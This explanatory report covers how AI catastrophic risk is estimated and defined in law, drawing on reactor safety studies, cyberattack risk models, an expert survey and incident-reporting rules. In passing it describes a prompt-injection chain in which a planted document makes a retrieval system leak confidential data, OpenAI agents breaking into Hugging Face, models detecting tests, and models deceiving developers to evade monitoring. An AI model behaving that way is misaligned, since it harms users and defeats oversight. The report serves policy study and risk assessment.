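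The alternative is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung agree that this approach is more principled because it addresses the harm itself, but they argue that risk estimates are still too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them directly. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

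Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.001 severe cyberattacks a year, or one in a thousand years. Its analysts think that 20 groups a year would try such an attack, and that each would have a 1 percent chance of success with the model's full help:

20 × 1% = 0.2 attacks a year

0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5%

The safeguards must stop at least 99.5 percent of the groups. If the chance of success were 0.1 percent instead, stopping 95 percent would be enough. The correct chance of success cannot be determined from any record of past attacks, which supports the case for caution about risk estimates. The calculation is still useful because it forces the company to state its assumptions and shows that stopping only 90 percent of the groups would be inadequate in either case.

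The compromise is most useful for deciding where to put a threshold, and less useful once a model has crossed the highest one. OpenAI then had to decide whether Astra's safeguards were enough, which is a judgement about the remaining risk with or without a numerical estimate. A published estimate, even one with a wide range, would have let outsiders challenge the assumptions behind it.

*Risk Tiers*, a 2025 proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would use risk more directly, sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and setting stricter requirements for higher tiers. Rough estimates would be enough if the tiers were broad. If each tier covered a tenfold range, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten would misplace a system by only one tier. But a system that often makes small errors could have the same expected harm as one that rarely causes a catastrophe, so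 the tiers would also need a separate limit for very large losses.

### Who sets the limits

OpenAI set the thresholds for Astra, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and approved the release. In nuclear power, a regulator sets the limits instead. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds for AI too.

A developer has advantages in judging its own models because it knows them better than anyone else and can act quickly, as OpenAI did within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical. But it also loses money and customers when it delays a release, and it can reorganise the people who advise caution. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

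In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has since given four outside organisations deep access to its internal models and systems. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Public reports from these groups would clearly improve on the evidence available when Astra came out. However, OpenAI chose the groups itself, and ITPro does not mention any power for them to stop a release.

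By 1 December OpenAI was proposing limits for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. This would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, but they did not specify who would enforce the limits. They suggest measuring ability using perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' progress on this measure, but outsiders cannot verify the values because they come from its internal code.

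## Estimating catastrophes that have not happened

In 1975 the United States had a few dozen commercial nuclear reactors, and none had ever had an accident that killed members of the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know how likely such an accident was. Its Reactor Safety Study, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, calculated the chance of a meltdown using records of smaller, more frequent failures, such as pumps that would not start. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) calls the study the first large-scale use of this approach to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Several groups have recently tried something similar for AI.

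### Fault trees and event trees

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and splits at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails. A fault tree begins with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

Take an invented reactor that has a serious leak once in 100 years. Either of two pumps can then cool the core, and each fails to start 3 times in 100. Both need the same power supply, which fails once in 10,000 times. Cooling is lost if both pumps fail or the power does, so the fault tree gives:

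3/100 × 3/100 + 1/10,000 = 1/1,000

The event tree combines this with the leak and the last safeguard, a containment building that lets radioactive material escape 1 time in 10:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 a year

Test records and repair logs can supply most of the numbers on the left, so analysts can estimate the risk without waiting for a catastrophe. But the calculation assumes that the list of failures is complete and that the pumps fail independently. If bad repairs often disable both pumps, so that the second fails half the time when the first does, cooling fails about 15 times in 1,000 and the final figure is fifteen times higher.

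The team modelled two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to 100 reactors. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary, which far more people read than the technical volumes, compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites.

In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but not its risk estimates. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also found the study so hard to follow that other experts could not check it properly, and they said the summary described its contents poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk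 figure as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The accident fitted that conclusion. A stuck valve caused a small leak, and confused operators cut back the emergency cooling. Workers had also left valves closed on both backup feedwater lines, so a single maintenance lapse had disabled two safeguards.

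The study's estimate of the overall meltdown rate held up less well. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. If the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, as the study estimated, the chance of one in that time was about 2 percent. One accident cannot establish the true rate, but it gave people good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low. The study was better at identifying which failures mattered than at estimating how often they would end in a meltdown. The NRC used its method much more widely in the following years.

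### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cybercrime is a natural place to try this for AI because smaller attacks are frequent. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, which is also meant for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

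The first step was to choose scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, then removed combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical, or in which they expected AI to make little difference. They then broke the yearly damage in each scenario into four factors. Suppose that 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000:

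50 × 10 × 2% × $200,000 = $2 million a year

If AI raises every factor by half, the result is:

75 × 15 × 3% × $300,000 ≈ $10 million a year

Damage rises fivefold, although none of the four changes would look alarming by itself. A company that tested only whether its model helped attacks succeed would see the rise from 2 to 3 percent and miss the other three changes.

An attack's chance of success is itself the product of the chances that each step works. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attack has ten steps and each works 80 percent of the time once the previous ones have worked, 11 percent of attacks succeed. If each step works 90 percent of the time,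 35 percent succeed.

The researchers then estimated baselines for the damage attackers would do without useful help from AI. They used police and government figures, security companies and news reports, mostly from years before criminals used AI widely. A security expert reviewed each baseline. The data are poor because attackers reveal little about their failures, and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations.

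To account for AI, the researchers measured its ability with two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. Experts estimated the value of each factor if attackers had a model able to solve a particular task and every easier one. The researchers then calculated the damage at two levels of ability. The first was the best performance they knew of in autumn 2025, 55 percent of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. The second was the ability to reliably do every task on both.

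Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI invited agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. The scenario had ten factors with five tasks for each, so each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. The experts then discussed their answers and did a second round of estimates. Because this took so much skilled work, the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

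The last step was to combine the uncertainties through Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Using the same expert for every factor matters because someone who is pessimistic about the number of attackers may also be pessimistic about the damage.

In the invented $2 million example, suppose an expert is 90 percent sure that each factor lies between half and double its stated value. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the 90 percent range for the damage is $500,000 to $8 million. Setting every factor to the low or high end of its range would give $125,000 or $32 million, but the factors are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. The average is about $2.9 million, above the central estimate, because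 the damage can exceed $2 million by much more than it can fall short.

### What the models found

With the AI of autumn 2025, the expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The first column shows the attackers' skill, from 1 for amateurs to 5 for the most capable states.

| Skill | Scenario | Expected damage with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deceptive emails to companies (phishing) | Higher, with the largest relative rise |
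| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic to stop it working | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small businesses | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large businesses | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

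No single factor explained the increases. In one scenario AI mainly added attackers, and in another it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed.

The two decreases may not be real. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, though they conceded that the most skilled would mostly avoid this. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if attackers are just as effective. In the invented example, removing all the uncertainty would cut the average damage from $2.9 million to $2 million.

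A larger problem appeared in the small-business ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare human experts with simulated ones. The humans sometimes estimated more than ten times as much added risk. The two groups' probabilities were within 6 percent of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70 percent lower. The risk estimate multiplies these numbers together, so if all three were 70 percent lower, the result would be about 37 times lower. Murray and colleagues think their simulated experts may have understated the total risk, which would affect most of the table.

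Agreement with the human experts would not have proved the simulated experts right. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. In a group of nine, one such mistake can noticeably change the result.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They see more promise in comparisons, such as which kinds of attack AI helps most. These comparisons still need care. Phishing showed the largest relative increase, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a persuasive email. The simulated experts had to infer that ability from hacking tasks and from what they already knew about language models.

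### What the benchmarks stand in for

The risk models use benchmarks because engineers cannot read a network's abilities from its weights. This requires assuming that a system's success at contest puzzles indicates how much it would help in a real attack. No data directly connect a Cybench score with, say, the number of ransomware gangs, so this connection is based on the experts' judgement.

The risk models treat an AI that can solve one task as able to solve all the easier ones, but different AI systems pass tasks in different orders. Two systems with the same score may therefore help with different steps of an attack, and the models would assign them the same risk.

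The models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, with no safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates, but the simulated experts may have lowered them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

AI systems have since moved well beyond the lower of the two levels. Progress was already fast, from GPT-4o solving 12.5 percent of Cybench tasks in May 2024 to the 55 percent assumed for autumn 2025. In the scenario about large infrastructure sites, the simulated experts consistently said that the AI of 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated attacks on software, but that a model able to complete both benchmarks probably could. About eight months after SaferAI published its models, GPT-6 Astra was building working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. That puts the best systems of late 2026 nearer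 the upper level, where the estimated damage was significantly higher. However, ordinary criminals do not have the unrestricted version of Astra, so the assumption of full access matters more than in 2025.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

SaferAI's models don't measure the risk from scenarios that the researchers left out. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on that problem. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the approach used in the Reactor Safety Study, into a method called "PRA for AI". The new method gives up some detail about each danger to cover more of them.

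The assessors start from a list of the system's features: its capabilities (what it can do, such as planning), its domain knowledge (what it knows about subjects such as biochemistry or computer security), and its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as using the internet). The list also covers the parts of the world that could suffer, from people's health to ecosystems. The assessors take one feature at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while the others stay fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then look at pairs of features, because knowledge of security flaws, for example, is more dangerous in a system that can also log in to other computers.

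For each serious possibility, assessors trace the steps from a feature of the AI system to the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up answers in a store of documents. Because the system can add outside documents to the store, an attacker can plant one that contains hidden instructions. The system later retrieves that document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Assessors can build this chain forwards from the feature, as in an event tree, or backwards from the leaked data, as in a fault tree.

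Wisakanto and colleagues also consider harm from AI systems that work well. A reactor is dangerous mainly when something breaks, whereas an AI system may competently plan an attack because somebody asked it to. They expect competence to cause the larger harms. They add that a mixture of competence and incompetence can create new dangers, for example when a system plans very well but is poor at foreseeing side effects.

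The assessors then give each chain a severity level and a likelihood level. Severity has six levels, from marginal but not trivial harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. These levels do not match those of the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues used. For likelihood, the assessors choose a band of odds instead of a single number. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise, and that a broad band is easier to justify.

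Bands are more honest, but their width multiplies too. Murray and colleagues report that PRA for AI suggests multiplying three chances: that a dangerous ability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. Suppose the assessors can say only that each lies between 1 and 10 percent. The product then lies between:

1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 1,000,000

10% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 1,000

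If the highest acceptable chance is 1 in 100, the system passes even at the top of the range. If it is 1 in 100,000, the estimate doesn't show whether the system passes, and the assessors know they need better evidence about at least one step. With that stricter limit, a single figure such as 1 in 30,000 would have made the system seem to fail clearly.

Team members who disagree compare their reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimate, so as not to understate the risk. This rule is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it produces a cautious estimate instead of a best guess. If the estimates for four steps are each double the true value, their product is sixteen times too high. Anyone comparing the result with a figure from another method would have to allow for this.

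Because AI systems are opaque and tests show only what a system has already managed to do, assessors have to use judgement to set the "highest plausible level" of a feature. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Because systems also vary, each assessment describes one system with particular tools and safeguards, and it can become outdated. If the developer retrains the system or connects it to the internet, several chains may change at once. Under the framework, assessors should write down their assumptions, so they can at least see which chains to revisit.

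The method produces a report card, a log of the reasoning, and a table that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood. Its first version was a spreadsheet that had only begun user testing. Murray and colleagues call its way of choosing scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. A small team could spend months on it and still have to decide which scenarios to analyze in as much detail as SaferAI gave to nine.

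### What 272 experts believe

A third approach is to ask people how likely a catastrophe is, without tracing the chain of events that would lead to it. Saeri and colleagues did this in a Delphi study published in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries who had worked in the field for at least two years or had made at least three substantial contributions to it. They ran three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

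The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, the expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. Giving 15 points to the top level meant a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and again assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

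With business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
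| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Even with practical measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent. Environmental damage and inequality with unemployment also remained above 10 percent.

Unlike Waymo's crash rates, which are counted crashes divided by miles driven, these percentages reflect how strongly experts believed a catastrophe would happen. No one has a record of five-year periods with and without AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe 10 percent as a convenient reference point, not an objective threshold. The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If those experts share a mistake, a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

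An average also hides disagreement. If eight of ten experts say 2 percent and the other two say 50 percent, the average is 11.6 percent, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed sharply over the probability of the worst level. They disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime.

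Nor can anyone combine the 24 figures into a total. If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10 percent and six at 5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%

But the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe counted under several categories, the total could be as low as 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a total, and they warn readers not to infer one.

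The definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. On the study's scale, a loss of $100 billion counts as much as a million deaths, and may be much easier to reach. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the figure were $500 billion, AI would need to increase it by only a fifth to reach the threshold, perhaps through millions of ordinary frauds. An expert who expected such losses from fraud and one who expected a deadly epidemic would both have put their points in the top level.

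The questions did not specify an AI system, so each expert had to imagine the systems of the next five years, how well developers would understand them and how people would use them. The description of "practical measures" was deliberately short, and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have pictured different policies. A critic of SaferAI's models can find the assumption about benchmark scores and change it. The experts' written reasons give some clues to what they assumed, but nobody can change one assumption and recalculate an expert's 20 percent.

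### A much lower forecast

Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, according to Saeri and colleagues. The highest of these estimates is about a sixtieth of their own figure for dangerous capabilities.

Much of the gap may come from the definition. In the tournament that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, a catastrophe meant some 800 million deaths instead of one million, and a financial loss did not count. The British line for industrial accidents gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. On that line, the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. If the real chances of AI catastrophes fell in the same way, an event 800 times larger would be 800 times less likely:

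21.5% ÷ 800 ≈ 0.03%

That is within the tournaments' range, so the two sets of figures could describe the same beliefs, but they probably don't, because nobody knows how fast the chances of an AI catastrophe fall as the death toll rises. Someone who fears an engineered pathogen might think that an epidemic able to kill a million people could easily kill a hundred million, in which case the definition would explain much less of the gap.

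Estimates also depend on who is asked. Saeri and colleagues asked specialists in AI risk, who may have entered the field because they were worried about it, and some of whom volunteered for the study. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than do superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. That record comes from questions that were settled within months or a few years, so it is weaker evidence of how well superforecasters can predict unprecedented disasters. The specialists know more about AI systems but have no such record.

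### What stands in the way of validation

Researchers usually test a risk model by giving it old data, having it predict years that have already passed, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the obstacles to doing this for AI, and published the results in September 2026. Murray and Wisakanto contributed to the paper, so some of its criticism comes from people who built the methods it discusses.

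One obstacle is the poor record of past attacks. Different sources give very different figures for the damage from the same kind of attack. Databases of software flaws usually do not record whether an attacker used AI, even when another source has confirmed it. Suppose a model predicts that AI will raise yearly losses from $2 million to $3 million. If one source puts the actual losses at $1.5 million and another at $4 million, a researcher could conclude either that losses fell or that they rose more than predicted.

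Measuring what AI adds to attacks is also getting harder, because researchers need to know what attackers would achieve without AI, and soon few attackers may work without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may have to recruit people, give AI to only some of them and compare the results. Such trials are expensive, and nobody can realistically run one on a state's intelligence service attacking a defence ministry. The trials also measure only the AI systems that exist at the time.

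Better benchmarks would help, but the workshop's participants worried that models reach the top scores too soon, that models may detect when they are being tested, and that companies report results in ways that are hard to compare. Expert judgement doesn't avoid these problems, because experts need test results and incident records to calibrate their judgements.

The numbers in a model also depend on one another, which makes estimation harder. A model with five uncertain numbers has ten pairs that could be connected, and one with ten has 45. Most current models treat the numbers as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. The same assumption made the invented reactor look fifteen times safer than it was. For example, one new AI ability could make several steps of a cyberattack easier at once and also attract new attackers.

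Rasmussen's team could not test its figure for meltdowns either, but anyone could check how often the pumps failed. AI risk models would be more credible if researchers checked their figures for the more common steps, such as the share of employees who open a malicious attachment or the number of ransomware groups active in a year. Figures for the rarer steps would still be guesses. Murray and colleagues point out a partial exception, which is that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the chance of one can have been. That record is little help in estimating the chance with better AI.

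### Whether a doubtful number is better than none

The best argument for numerical estimates is that people can find out when an estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues note that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is consistent with almost any outcome. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the recorded damage hardly changes, researchers have to explain why. Defences may have improved, which SaferAI's models leave out, and in that case the researchers know what to add. Numbers also help experts find where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may discover that they agree on the number of attackers but that their estimates of the damage differ a hundredfold.

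The argument against numerical estimates is that people often repeat them without their caveats. Few people who heard the comparison between reactors and meteorites had read about the uncertainties. People could just as easily repeat that "experts give AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance" and leave out the $100 billion threshold. Numbers can also make a poor argument look scientific. Multiplying a made-up probability by 800 million deaths will make almost anything seem urgent. Even the lowest tournament forecast, 0.01 percent, gives 80,000 expected deaths.

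A reasonable test of an uncertain estimate is whether the decision would be the same across its whole range. Suppose a government could halve the damage in the invented cyberattack example, which was estimated at $500,000 to $8 million a year. That would prevent $250,000 to $4 million of damage a year. A programme that costs $100,000 a year is worth buying anywhere in that range, so the estimate is useful despite its uncertainty. If the programme costs $1 million a year, it is worth buying in only part of the range, and it would make sense to improve the least certain of the four factors before deciding.

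By this test, even the Delphi study is of some use. If its experts overstated the danger from AI capabilities a hundredfold, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 0.2 percent over five years, or roughly 1 in 2,300 a year. That is more than twice the British limit for accidents that kill 50 people at a single industrial site. The comparison is loose, but it supports spending more on prevention even if the experts' figure is far too high.

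Using a doubtful number to permit something is much riskier. If a developer calculates that a new model has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, the real chance is 1 in 1,000, and nothing in the record would reveal the mistake in time. To rely on such a low figure, the developer would first need evidence that other people could check, both for each step and for the claim that the steps do not fail together. None of the three methods provides that yet. For now, the chains of events are more useful than the overall probabilities, because they show which step a safeguard would interrupt even when nobody can estimate how often the whole chain would occur.

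## Legal definitions of serious and catastrophic harm

Lawmakers cannot wait for reliable probabilities, because a law must specify in advance which AI systems it covers and which events companies must report. The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies most AI systems by their use, and the largest general-purpose models by the amount of computing used to train them. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act focus on the size of the harm, but they also apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

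### The AI Act's categories

The AI Act bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, can also be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Providers of ordinary customer-service chatbots only have to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of most other systems have no new duties.

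The Act's definition of a "serious incident" has no minimum number of victims. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

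Providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents once the high-risk duties take effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than planned, respectively.

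The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models.

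That definition has no numerical threshold, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion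 in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
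- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available in similar form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as damage either, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators.

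California's SB 53 sets a low threshold for catastrophe compared with other definitions. Serious injuries to 51 people meet it, but they are level 3 on the five-level scale of Saeri and colleagues, where a catastrophe starts at a million deaths. The threshold is close to the 50 deaths in the British criterion for industrial sites, but the British regulator also limits how often such an accident may happen, whereas SB 53 sets no maximum probability. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. Jackson and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act specifies how to assess the risk. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

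New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to match California's law. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same cut-offs, the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the amendment also adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds.

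Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of developers, which California's SB 53 does not. California's legislators had planned audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million, but dropped both to reduce opposition to the bill. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. Without audits, the state learns whether a developer follows its published rules mainly from the developer itself or from an employee who speaks up.

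### Who has to report what

Developers in California must report "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
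- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports. CSIS, an American think tank, notes in its comparison *Toward a Federal Framework* that the deadlines in both the code and SB 53 depend on how severe the incident is.

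| Rule | Event | Report to | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after there is reason to believe it happened | 1 January 2027 |
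| RAISE Act | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| EU code of practice, largest models | Serious incident | The Commission's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, for companies that sign |

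The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the reporting period earlier than California's rule does. A developer has 72 hours to report after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by waiting to conclude that one has. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. If the attack had been reportable, the deadline would have been 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the EU code's limit for cybersecurity breaches and 4 August under California's rule. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all three deadlines.

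### A wrong dose

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot tells a nurse that the correct dose is ten times what it should be, and one patient suffers lasting kidney damage. The American state laws do not require this event to be reported, because only one person was hurt and a wrong answer is neither deception nor, on any ordinary reading, loss of control.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct, involving weapons, autonomous crime and escape from control. Mistakes are the most common way for AI systems to cause harm, but they are not included. It therefore appears that an AI system could injure 1,000 patients with the same wrong dose without causing a catastrophe under the law.

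In the EU, the duty to report serious harm depends on what the company sold. The manufacturer of a program sold as a medical device already has to report serious harm under the rules for devices. Asking a general chatbot about medicine does not make it a high-risk system. But if the model behind the chatbot is one of the largest, the model's developer must report serious harm to even one person's health, and must do so within 15 days if it has signed the code. The developer can only report harm it knows about, and a hospital may never tell it.

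### A hospital network shut by an attack

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a network of ten hospitals and lock its files. The hospitals lose $300 million over two weeks, and two patients die after ambulances take them elsewhere.

Under California's SB 53, the main issue is whether the criminals or the model ran the attack. If the criminals directed it and used the model for help, it does not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, even if hundreds of patients die. Expert-level help from a model counts for weapons of mass destruction, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If the criminals gave an agent a target and left it alone, the attack would be of a kind the definition covers, but two deaths and $300 million are both below the cut-offs. The developer might still have to report a loss of control that caused death.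 However, SB 53 does not define loss of control, and the developer could answer that the agent did what its users wanted.

EU rules are more likely to apply. Two people died, and the Act covers harm that a system causes indirectly, so a signatory would have ten days to report once it knew that its model was involved. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches may apply too. The two-day limit probably would not apply, because it requires an irreversible disruption and the hospitals reopened. The hospitals would usually have to report the attack under other laws, but they may not know that the criminals used AI or whose model they used.

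### A break-in with little damage

The Hugging Face attack was a real test of the state laws, because agents broke into another company without hurting anyone or destroying much. On 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

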